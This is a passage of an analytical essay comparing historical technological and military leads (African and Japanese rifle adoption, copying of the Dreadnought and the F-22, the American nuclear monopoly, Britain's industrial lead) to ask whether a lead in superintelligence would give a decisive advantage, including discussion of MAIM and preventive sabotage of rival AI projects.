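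The Italians stopped selling to Menelik, but Russia and France continued to supply him. According to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*, Russia wanted to help a fellow Orthodox Christian country, while France wanted to stop Italy expanding. More rifles came through the eastern city of Harar, which had trade links to the Red Sea. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare estimates that Menelik's army may have had as many as 100,000 breech-loading rifles by 1896, mostly single-shot models that European armies had first used within the previous 30 years.

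On 1 March 1896 about 100,000 Ethiopians met fewer than 20,000 Italian and Eritrean soldiers near Adwa. The Italian columns lost touch with one another in the mountains, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one by one, killing around 6,000 men. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year. Italy was a weaker opponent than Britain or France would have been. McLachlan notes in *Armies of the Adowa Campaign 1896* that it had become a single country only in 1861 and came late to the race for colonies. But two years later at Omdurman, an army with mostly older rifles lost 10,000 men to a force not much larger than Italy's.

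In Horowitz's terms, breech-loading rifles cost Menelik a lot of money but required little reorganisation. Local chiefs already raised their own fighters, and many stockpiled guns and gave them to their best men. A fighter with a rifle was far more dangerous, but he still served the same chief and lived the same way.

Japan's leaders changed much more. After overthrowing the shogun's government in 1868, they abolished the domains of the regional lords, replaced payments in rice with a land tax paid in money, and in 1873 introduced conscription. Conscription ended the samurai's special position as the country's warriors. Some of them rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them. French and later German officers helped train the army, and by the 1880s Japanese arsenals were making a rifle of Japanese design. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

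Ethiopia still depended on foreign factories for modern weapons when Italy attacked again in 1935. This time the Italians had aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and they took the capital in seven months. Buying rifles had closed an earlier gap in weapons, but it did little to help Ethiopia match these newer ones. Japan, by contrast, could respond to new weapons by making its own.

Japan and Ethiopia had time that the Aztecs and Incas lacked. Pizarro captured Atahualpa at their first meeting, and the Incas could have bought steel swords only from the Spaniards who had come to conquer them. Japan had fifteen years between the arrival of American warships in 1853 and the revolution of 1868, and several more decades before it fought a major foreign war. Menelik had years to stockpile rifles, and enough competing sellers that he could keep buying after losing one.

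Having time and willing sellers did not always let a country catch up. China had half a century after the First Opium War, and in the 1880s it bought two German battleships that were bigger than any ship in the Japanese fleet, but Japan still defeated it. China had found the money for modern ships but had not combined its regional fleets into one navy, and most of the others did little to help the northern fleet when war came, much as Horowitz's theory would predict.

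### Why a fighter is harder to copy than a battleship

All of these cases are more than a century old. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have since become so complex that copying the best ones is now slow and difficult, even with modern communications and computer espionage.

They point out that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them might interfere with others. With 500 parts there are about 125,000 possible pairs, and with 300,000 there are about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines in the American F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. The margins for error have also shrunk. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

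A copier therefore needs very specialised equipment. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet propellers for its submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The copier also needs tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. In the past, one inventor could know most of a design and take it abroad. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy or defector can reveal only a small part of what the group knows.

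Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. In 2017, six years after F-22 production ended, a study for the US Air Force found that restarting it would cost about $10 billion.

Their main evidence is a comparison between Germany's copying of a British battleship and China's copying of an American fighter. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had little more than ten years' experience building modern battleships, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its navy, opposed larger ships because their cost might lose him political support. German yards kept designing obsolete ships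 until late 1905, though they had known about the new idea since 1903.

Even so, Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. By 1911 its companies were making modern turbines without foreign help. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as good as eight inches from a British supplier. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, according to the Gillis' figures.

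The spread of modern battleship technology did not end Britain's control of the sea, because Germany matched the quality of Britain's ships but not their number. In 1909, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, Britain's naval minister warned that its lead in modern battleships could shrink to 16 against Germany's 13 by 1911. Britain responded by building many more. At Jutland, its 28 modern battleships faced Germany's 16, and the German fleet went home.

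China had many more ways to learn about the F-22, the stealth fighter the United States brought into service in 2005. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. It also had the F-117 from Serbia, help from Russia and Israel, and joint ventures with Western aircraft companies. Between 2010 and 2015, it spent about $22 billion on engine development. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. By the Gillis' account, the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 in 2019, because it was easier to detect from the sides and rear and lacked a powerful, reliable engine.

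### Replies to the Gillis

Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, questioned the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The *Dreadnought* mainly combined existing technologies, so a country with good steelworks and shipyards had most of what it needed to build one. Farley also thought that the argument had little bearing on simpler weapons that continue to spread, such as cruise missiles, and that it neglected the arms trade. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that their theory is meant to explain why copying has become harder over time, not differences between innovations of the same period. But their two cases differ in both period and type of innovation, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in difficulty comes from the passage of time.

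China also started out very poor, while Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial countries in 1906. The Gillis argue that China's faster growth should have made copying easier, since its economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017 and Germany's grew by only 88% over a similar period. But an economy that can grow more than thirtyfold in 26 years must have started from a very low level. Japan's F-2 fighter gives the Gillis a better answer to this objection. Japan in the 1980s and 1990s was rich, led the world in much of high technology and had American help, yet its aircraft was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

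Events since 2019 are harder for them to explain. In *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Justin Bronk estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020, when the aircraft was still fairly immature. By mid-2025 it had about 300, and factories were reportedly building about 120 a year of a more mature version. The United States bought fewer than 200 F-22s, though it has since built many more F-35s.

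China's aircraft engines, which the Gillis considered one of its worst weaknesses, have also improved. China founded a national aircraft engine company in 2016. *How Beijing built arms industry to rival the West* (Wong, 2025) reports that less than ten years later, China's newest stealth fighters were entering service with Chinese engines. VietNamNet's *Siêu tiêm kích J-20A so găng F-22, F-35* reports that in 2026 China began mass production of J-20s with an engine that has more thrust than the F-22's. The F-22 still has the best reputation for stealth from all directions.

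In some areas, China has overtaken the countries it was copying. Bronk finds that two Chinese air-to-air missiles outrange their American and European equivalents. In May 2025, Pakistani pilots flying Chinese fighters used an export version of one of these missiles to shoot down at least one of the Indian Air Force's French-built Rafales. Chinese pilots have also improved, partly because experienced former Western aircrew have trained them.

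The Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply, not that it was bound to fail. On speed they were largely right. Germany took three to five years to match the *Dreadnought*, while China took 12 years after the F-22's arrival to put a rival into service and several more to make it a mature aircraft. So a lead in modern weapons can last far longer than one did in 1906. The American lead still eroded, and against a rival as large and determined as China it lasted about 20 years at most in several areas that matter in war.

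China also didn't need an equal of the F-22 to make American operations near its coast much more dangerous. According to Bronk, it now has missiles and aircraft that can threaten airbases, aircraft carriers and refuelling tankers at distances of 1,000 kilometres or more. Without tankers and nearby bases, the United States can keep only a few of its stealth fighters over the western Pacific at a time, however good they are.

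## Nuclear weapons: a monopoly that was not used to attack, and the limits set by retaliation

The American lead over China in stealth aircraft lasted more than ten years but never gave the United States a way to take China over. The United States had a complete monopoly on atomic bombs, but only for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which comments on a scenario about superintelligence, Scott Alexander writes that a country that has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them automatically wins every conflict with a country that has none.

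President Harry Truman also expected a great advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb.

### How many bombs there were

The United States began the period with almost no bombs. These official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.

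| Year | Bombs | Total yield (kilotons) | Average per bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 25 |

The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, puts the Hiroshima bomb at 13.5 kilotons, so the later bombs were one and a half to two times as powerful. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher counts than the official ones, such as 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948. The official figures are probably better, but even the higher ones are small for a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union. In September 1945 air force planners calculated that they would need at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to destroy its ability to fight. By the official count, the United States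 passed the lower number only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

The United States had atomic bombs in April 1947 but could not have dropped one immediately. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012), the civilian agency that had just taken over the bombs told Truman that month that the stockpile was very small, that none of the bombs was ready for use and that few people knew how to assemble one. Truman, who had been president for two years, was visibly shocked.

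Each bomb weighed about five tons, and only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry it. The air force had roughly thirty of these in early 1948. Their crews also had trouble aiming. At a test in the Pacific in July 1946, a crew that had practised for months missed a bright red battleship by nearly half a mile, in perfect weather and with nobody shooting at them. A bomb that missed by that much would still wreck the middle of a city, since the Hiroshima bomb flattened nearly everything within a mile, but it might spare a steelworks on the outskirts.

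Hardly anyone knew how weak the arsenal was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reports a 1949 speech by Brien McMahon, the senator who had written the main law on atomic energy. He complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500. The secrecy may have made the monopoly look stronger than it was, which would have been useful for a bluff. It also left most of the people who called for threats or war not knowing what the country could do.

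### What an attack would have achieved

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked for an estimate of what the planned air attack would do to the Soviet Union. Six officers from the air force, army and navy delivered it in May 1949. The war plan they studied called for atomic attacks on 70 cities in about 30 days. It needed 133 bombs, more than twice as many as the United States had at the end of 1948.

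Harmon, Rice and colleagues expected in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that if every one of those bombs reached its target, up to 2.7 million people would die and the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40% of its industrial capacity. They did not expect it to surrender. They thought the attack would not seriously weaken the Communist leaders' control and would convince most Soviet people that their government's propaganda about America was true. Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although they would later run short of fuel.

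These conclusions are believable because the Soviet Union had just fought on through a war with Germany that killed some 27 million of its people and destroyed many of its factories. Japan did surrender after two bombs, but it had already lost its navy and most of its merchant ships, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. Harmon's committee was told not to consider how many bombers would reach their targets, so the real damage would probably have been smaller than it estimated.

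The officers still recommended using the bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly, but they saw the bomb as one part of a long war. Holloway describes the plan that the American military chiefs approved in December 1949, in which the Western allies would lose the European continent, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944. He finds that Soviet planners imagined much the same war. Alexander is therefore wrong about the early monopoly. In 1948 the United States could have killed a great many Soviet citizens, but it would not have won quickly, and the attempt would have led to another occupation of Western Europe.

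### The Baruch Plan and the Berlin blockade

In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, offering to give up its nuclear monopoly on certain conditions. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would have free access, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would hand over its bombs only after the system was running.

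The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards, and it insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out. The offer was generous by the standards of earlier technological leaders, none of which had proposed to give their best weapon to an international body. The order of the steps also suited the United States, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. If the plan later collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to build a bomb.

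Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. Stalin expected such pressure anyway and decided to be stubborn. American officials had hoped he would be more flexible at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but the Soviet delegation took a hard line. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war and also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened.

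The monopoly did not deter Stalin from blocking the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin in June 1948. More than two million people lived there, surrounded by Soviet-held territory. Truman supplied the city by air instead of sending an armed convoy, and in July he moved B-29s to Europe as a signal. None of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin gave up the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may help explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, but the airlift also defeated the blockade by keeping the city fed and heated through the winter.

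The clearest benefit for the United States was the confidence that, in Holloway's view, the bomb gave Americans to promise to defend Western Europe. They made that promise in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, and it has lasted far longer than the monopoly.

### The people who wanted to act first

A preventive war is an attack made now because the attacker expects the balance of power to get worse for it later. Suppose a war now would do the attacker 10 units of harm, and a war in ten years would do 100. Fighting now makes sense only if the later war is more than 10% likely and fighting now would remove the danger. If a war now would do 60 units of harm, the later war has to be more than 60% likely.

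Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected Stalin to give in but was prepared for war if Stalin did not. Russell later denied having held this view, then admitted that he had. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes his position as a proposal for preventive nuclear strikes, leaving out the ultimatum.

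The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb and founded game theory, seems to have wanted to attack the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. According to Alexander, he wanted to bomb it in 1947. The usual evidence is a remark that *Life* magazine printed after his death in 1957. He had said that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they proposed five o'clock, why not one o'clock. Writers usually date the remark to 1950, after the first Soviet test, so it is weak evidence about what he wanted during the monopoly.

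Both men assumed an early war would do little harm, at least compared with a later one. The military's secret estimates suggest that it would have done great harm, above all to America's allies.

Military men thought similarly. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed strongly that their country should never strike first. In August 1950, when Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly called for starting a war to compel peace, the State Department disowned his speech. A few days later, the air force suspended the general in charge of its war college for telling a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

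### Was it restraint or inability?

The political scientist George Quester wrote a book, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), about why the United States made so little use of its advantage. There are several good explanations, and they are hard to separate because each would have led to the same restraint.

The United States had practical reasons not to use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. It had few bombs, and the Soviet army could punish an attack by overrunning America's friends in Europe, so the army was a deterrent even before the Soviet Union had a nuclear weapon. American intelligence was also poor. The CIA thought a Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, so few officials felt in 1948 that time was running out, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb before they could change their minds. Officials also knew little about where the Soviet bomb factories were.

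Others think morality mattered most. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), which the Pentagon commissioned from the University of Maryland, lists several reasons and concludes that the most important was probably a strong American aversion to starting wars. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin was much less of a gambler than Hitler. In terms of the example above, Kennan thought the later war was unlikely, so there was no need to fight an early one.

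By the early 1950s, the practical obstacles to an American attack on the Soviet Union had shrunk. The United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons in 1953 and 1,703 in 1954, with many more aircraft to carry them. The Soviet Union probably had between 100 and 200, and few ways of delivering them to American cities. The United States was thus in a much better position to attack than in 1948. *A "Wasting Asset"* (Trachtenberg, 1988) showed that senior officials in these years took the idea of preventive war far more seriously than historians had realised. In 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether America's duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected the idea the following year.

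Trachtenberg also found that the changing balance affected policy without causing a war. American leaders were very careful not to widen the Korean War in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and took more risks after rearming.

Until about 1949 the United States could not have subdued the Soviet Union without sacrifices that no government would have accepted, so we can infer little about its morals from the absence of an attack. In the early 1950s it could have wrecked the Soviet Union while suffering much less damage at home, and it held back. Fear for Western Europe was still one reason for this, but moral objections were probably another. A National Security Council paper of April 1950 had argued both that a surprise attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

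Only the United States has ever held a nuclear monopoly, so its behaviour is limited evidence of how another country would have acted. It was a democracy that had just finished a world war, and Stalin might have behaved quite differently if only the Soviet Union had had the bomb. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that existing theories and histories still do not fully explain important American choices about nuclear weapons, so it is too early to rank with confidence the reasons the United States did not attack.

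### Do more bombs win crises?

A country that does not want to use its nuclear weapons might still benefit from having more of them than its rival. Two statistical studies of this question, published in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization*, reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear-armed states. His data had 52 cases, each covering one state's side of a confrontation with another. The side with more warheads achieved its main goal just over half the time, while the side with fewer did so about one time in six. He argues that a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks. Neither side would choose a nuclear war, but each can let the danger grow. The side with more warheads would suffer less in a war, so it can accept a little more danger before backing down.

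Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change what it was doing. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for threats by other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threatening a nuclear attack to gain a province or an island is hard to believe, because using the bomb would ruin the territory and bring worldwide condemnation and perhaps retaliation.

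The two studies measure different things. Kroenig counts a crisis as a success if a state keeps what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Both may well be right, and nuclear superiority may help states to resist demands but not to impose their own.

Both studies also have problems. Kroenig's 52 cases come from only about 20 crises, and cases from the same crisis are not independent evidence. The side with more warheads was usually the United States, which was also richer and had more allies, so it is hard to tell how much the warheads contributed. Sechser and Fuhrmann's sample leaves out states that gave in before being threatened. If nuclear states get their easy wins that way, the threats they do make are mostly in hard cases, and a low success rate is to be expected.

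Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, takes a view closer to Sechser and Fuhrmann's. He argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. Kroenig's data provide no direct evidence about the monopoly, because each of his cases had to include two nuclear powers.

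### China, 1963 to 1964

The United States had a second chance, in much better conditions, to stop a rival from getting the bomb. By 1963 it had well over 20,000 nuclear weapons and China had none. China was also quarrelling with the Soviet Union, its only powerful ally. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified papers to reconstruct what followed.

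In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Meanwhile, American officials studied ways to stop it, including sabotage, raids by Chinese Nationalist agents from Taiwan, a blockade and bombing.

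Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote the most influential argument against attacking China's nuclear plants. He expected China to have only a few weapons for a long time and to be careful with them, because the United States could destroy the country. He also argued that an attack might miss some of the plants and would only delay the programme, and that most of the world would blame the United States. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They were willing to consider acting jointly with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

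That bomb contained enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. Bombing the plutonium reactor might therefore have left the source of the bomb's uranium untouched.

Other states have carried out such attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and the attackers expected any retaliation to be bearable. The Office of Net Assessment report notes that most countries accepted the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, but even the United States voted to condemn Israel's attack in 1981.

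### Could superintelligence remove the ability to retaliate?

China's few bombs eventually grew into a force that could survive an attack and strike back. Such forces are now the biggest difference between a lead in AI and the leads of earlier centuries. Russia or China could destroy Washington even while losing a war, which the Aztecs could not do to Seville. Leopold Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the lead of the Gulf War coalition, but for his comparison to hold, superintelligence would also have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation.

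*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. First, the owner's military capability must jump very quickly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. Second, the new capability must undermine rivals' nuclear deterrents, because the advantage is not decisive if a rival can still credibly threaten to destroy cities in return.

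Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI could meet the second condition. It might make the ocean "transparent", so that an attacker could find nuclear submarines. It might locate missile launchers that move by road, or run a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. It might also produce deceptions so elaborate that a rival no longer knew what was happening.

Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and an attack together with missile defences stops each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. On average three still arrive, and the chance that none does is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Even at 99.9%, the chance of stopping them all is about 74%, so a leader would be accepting roughly a one-in-four risk of losing at least one city. In reality the warheads would not fail independently. A cyberattack on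 the command system might disable all of them together, while one undetected submarine might carry dozens.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end mutual deterrence, because an attacker would have to solve several difficult physical problems at once and the other side could respond with decoys, jamming and more missiles. They may be underestimating how quickly a superintelligence could make progress on those problems. But even a superintelligence could not rehearse the whole attack against the real target, so a leader would have to rely on a prediction and risk losing cities if it were wrong. A cautious government would probably want to be much closer to certain, as American leaders did when they had far more bombs than the Soviet Union.

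An AI leader might gain a lot without removing a rival's nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish full dominance from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could cripple a rival's power grid or defeat its conventional forces while the rival's nuclear deterrent stayed intact. Kroenig's dispute with Sechser and Fuhrmann matters here because, if the weaker side's nuclear threats are credible only when its survival is at stake, it might have to accept many smaller defeats.

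### Would rivals attack the leader first?

Both papers predict that a leader's rivals will act before its superintelligence is finished, for the same reason that some Americans wanted to act before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but they draw very different conclusions from this prediction.

Katzke and Futerman see the risk of war as a reason not to race. They see three ways the United States could race while avoiding that risk. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. It could keep its progress secret, but the power stations, chips and researchers involved would be hard to hide. Or China could think it had a good chance of winning, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Preventing spying would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but it would also give them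 more reason to attack.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it believes the other will. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). A little trust would be enough, because holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

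The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning a race alone. If that value is 9, a state needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back. If it is more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman justify the low value by the risks of war, loss of control of the AI, and its owners overthrowing democracy at home. But governments that think these risks are small will value winning much more highly. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, a state will go ahead if it sees a 10% chance of losing control by doing so and a 20% chance that its rival will develop the AI if it doesn't.

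The paper proposes an agreement with inspections, and suggests this could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is probably the weakest part of the paper, because the same data centres, chips and models can serve customers and do research on the next generation, and a company might approach superintelligence while selling ordinary products.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to dominate AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could start with spying, then secretly corrupt the model's training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort use missiles. They think burying a data centre would not help much, because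 construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the project in the meantime. They claim that MAIM already describes relations between the major AI powers. They have little faith in promises to stop that can't be checked, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the proposal. They doubted that a state could count on stopping a rival's AI programme by attacking it, and they warned that such attacks could start the war they were meant to prevent. Mutual destruction required a state to retaliate only after it had suffered a nuclear attack, when it had little left to lose, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack a nuclear power in peacetime because of what that power's AI might become.

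Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), asks how a rival would know when to act. A missile silo is visible from space, but a better training method may leave almost no trace. A state could miss the decisive advance or bomb a harmless project. The CIA misjudged the timing of the Soviet atomic programme by about four years, even though that programme needed mines, reactors and tens of thousands of workers. Hendrycks and a colleague reply that spies can learn a good deal about AI companies, and that an uncertain threat can still deter.

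The record of preventive attacks also supports MAIM less than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. The paper cites Russell and the American plans against China as signs that states may act drastically when a rival is about to gain a great advantage. But Truman and Eisenhower did not attack the Soviet Union, and Johnson did not attack China, even though both countries were far weaker in nuclear weapons than the United States is today. If governments so often tolerate a rival's new weapon, a leader in AI may reasonably expect its rivals to do the same.

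Sabotage by computer is easier to imagine, because it is deniable and kills few people. The United States and Israel used a worm called Stuxnet to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It seems to have delayed Iran's programme by a year or so, and Iran went on to install many more centrifuges. Such a delay might matter much more in a close race for superintelligence. But a state that can only delay its rival has to keep finding new ways into its rival's systems, against defenders who may have better AI than it does.

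## Industrial and communications leads as sources of power over rivals

An industrial lead gives a country power over its rivals only if the lead pays for armed forces or makes the rivals depend on something the country controls. Britain's greatest technological lead in the nineteenth century was in industry, and for a time it did both.

### Britain's industrial lead

In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch published estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing, in per cent:

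| Year | Britain | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 29.8 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 19.7 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 6.2 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 32.0 | 3.6 |

Britain's share of all output, including farming and services, was much smaller. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) puts it at 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820, 9.0% in 1870 and 8.2% in 1913. Maddison warned that figures from before 1820 involve more conjecture, and he disagreed with Bairoch about how Asia compared with Europe.

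Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers how far AI could raise the leading country's share of world output. Davidson writes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar increase would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%. Maddison's data show an eightfold rise, but over a longer period, from 1500, when Britain's share was 1.1%, to 1870. A footnote in the paper gives the period as 1500 to 1900.

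Much of that rise came before the industrial revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760. The share roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, but less than doubled between 1820 and 1870. The choice of starting date makes a large difference to Davidson's calculation. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now about 1 to 3. Multiplying American output by eight makes the ratio 8 to 3, which gives the US 73% of the total, while multiplying it by three makes the ratio 3 to 3, which gives the US half.

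A country's share of world output is a poor guide to which countries it can defeat. By Maddison's figures, China's economy was six times the size of Britain's in 1820 and nearly twice its size in 1870, yet Britain won the First Opium War between those years. Most of what China produced was food for its own people. Britain produced about six times as much per person as China in 1870, so its government could tax and borrow far more.

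Britain spent some of that wealth on its navy. For much of the nineteenth century, its army and navy together cost only about 2 or 3% of national income, and in 1889 Parliament decided that the navy should be at least as strong as the next two largest combined. Just before the First World War, British yards were still building around 60% of the world's merchant ships. Britain also had the best steam coal and a chain of ports where ships could load it. When Russia sent its Baltic fleet around the world to fight Japan in 1904, Britain refused to let it refuel in British ports, and the Russians had to hire German coal ships to accompany it.

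Industry and empire also supported each other. Steamships and rifles made colonies cheaper to conquer, and the colonies then bought British goods. The colonial government in India kept duties on British cloth low or abolished them, and India became the Lancashire mills' biggest customer. By 1913 Britain ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people.

Britain at first tried to use its industrial lead to hold back the countries that would overtake it, but it later stopped. In the eighteenth century, Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting textile machinery. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire mill and memorized the designs, sailed to America and was soon running a cotton mill in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and on exporting machinery in 1843. British investors then lent heavily to American railways.

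The United States already led in output per industrial worker while Britain's share of manufacturing was still rising. Works in Progress' *the decline and fall of britain* reports that American industry produced 50% more per worker than British industry in 1870, and twice as much by the eve of the First World War. America took longer to overtake Britain in income per person because so many Americans still farmed. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes the rise of the United States and Germany past Britain mainly to workers leaving agriculture and to improvements in services, and less to changes in how productive their factories were compared with Britain's.

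The United States also overtook Britain because it was larger. It had more than twice Britain's population in 1913, so it did not need to be much more productive to have a far larger economy. Britain could hardly have prevented this by keeping its machines secret. Yet Britain held India until 1947 and most of its African colonies for longer, decades after it had lost its industrial lead.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

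Until recently, most scholars who linked technology to the rise of great powers focused on which country dominated the newest industries. In this leading-sector theory, a country that is first in a fast-growing industry, such as cotton in the 1780s or chemicals in the 1880s, earns near-monopoly profits from it. It becomes the leading economy and remains so until another country dominates the next set of industries.

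The political scientist Jeffrey Ding rejects the leading-sector theory, in which the gains come early, in a few industries, and go to the innovator. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding thinks the important technologies are general-purpose ones, which improve for decades and are useful almost everywhere. In his account, the gains come late, across many industries, and go to the country that spreads these technologies most widely through its own economy. To do that, a country needs enough ordinary engineers to put them to use.

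Drezner, Wei and Solingen summarise Ding's three historical cases in a discussion of the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025):

- In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead because machinery and the factory system spread quickly through its economy. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.
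- In the second, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States became the economic leader. Americans spread machine tools and standardised production across many industries, and applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did.
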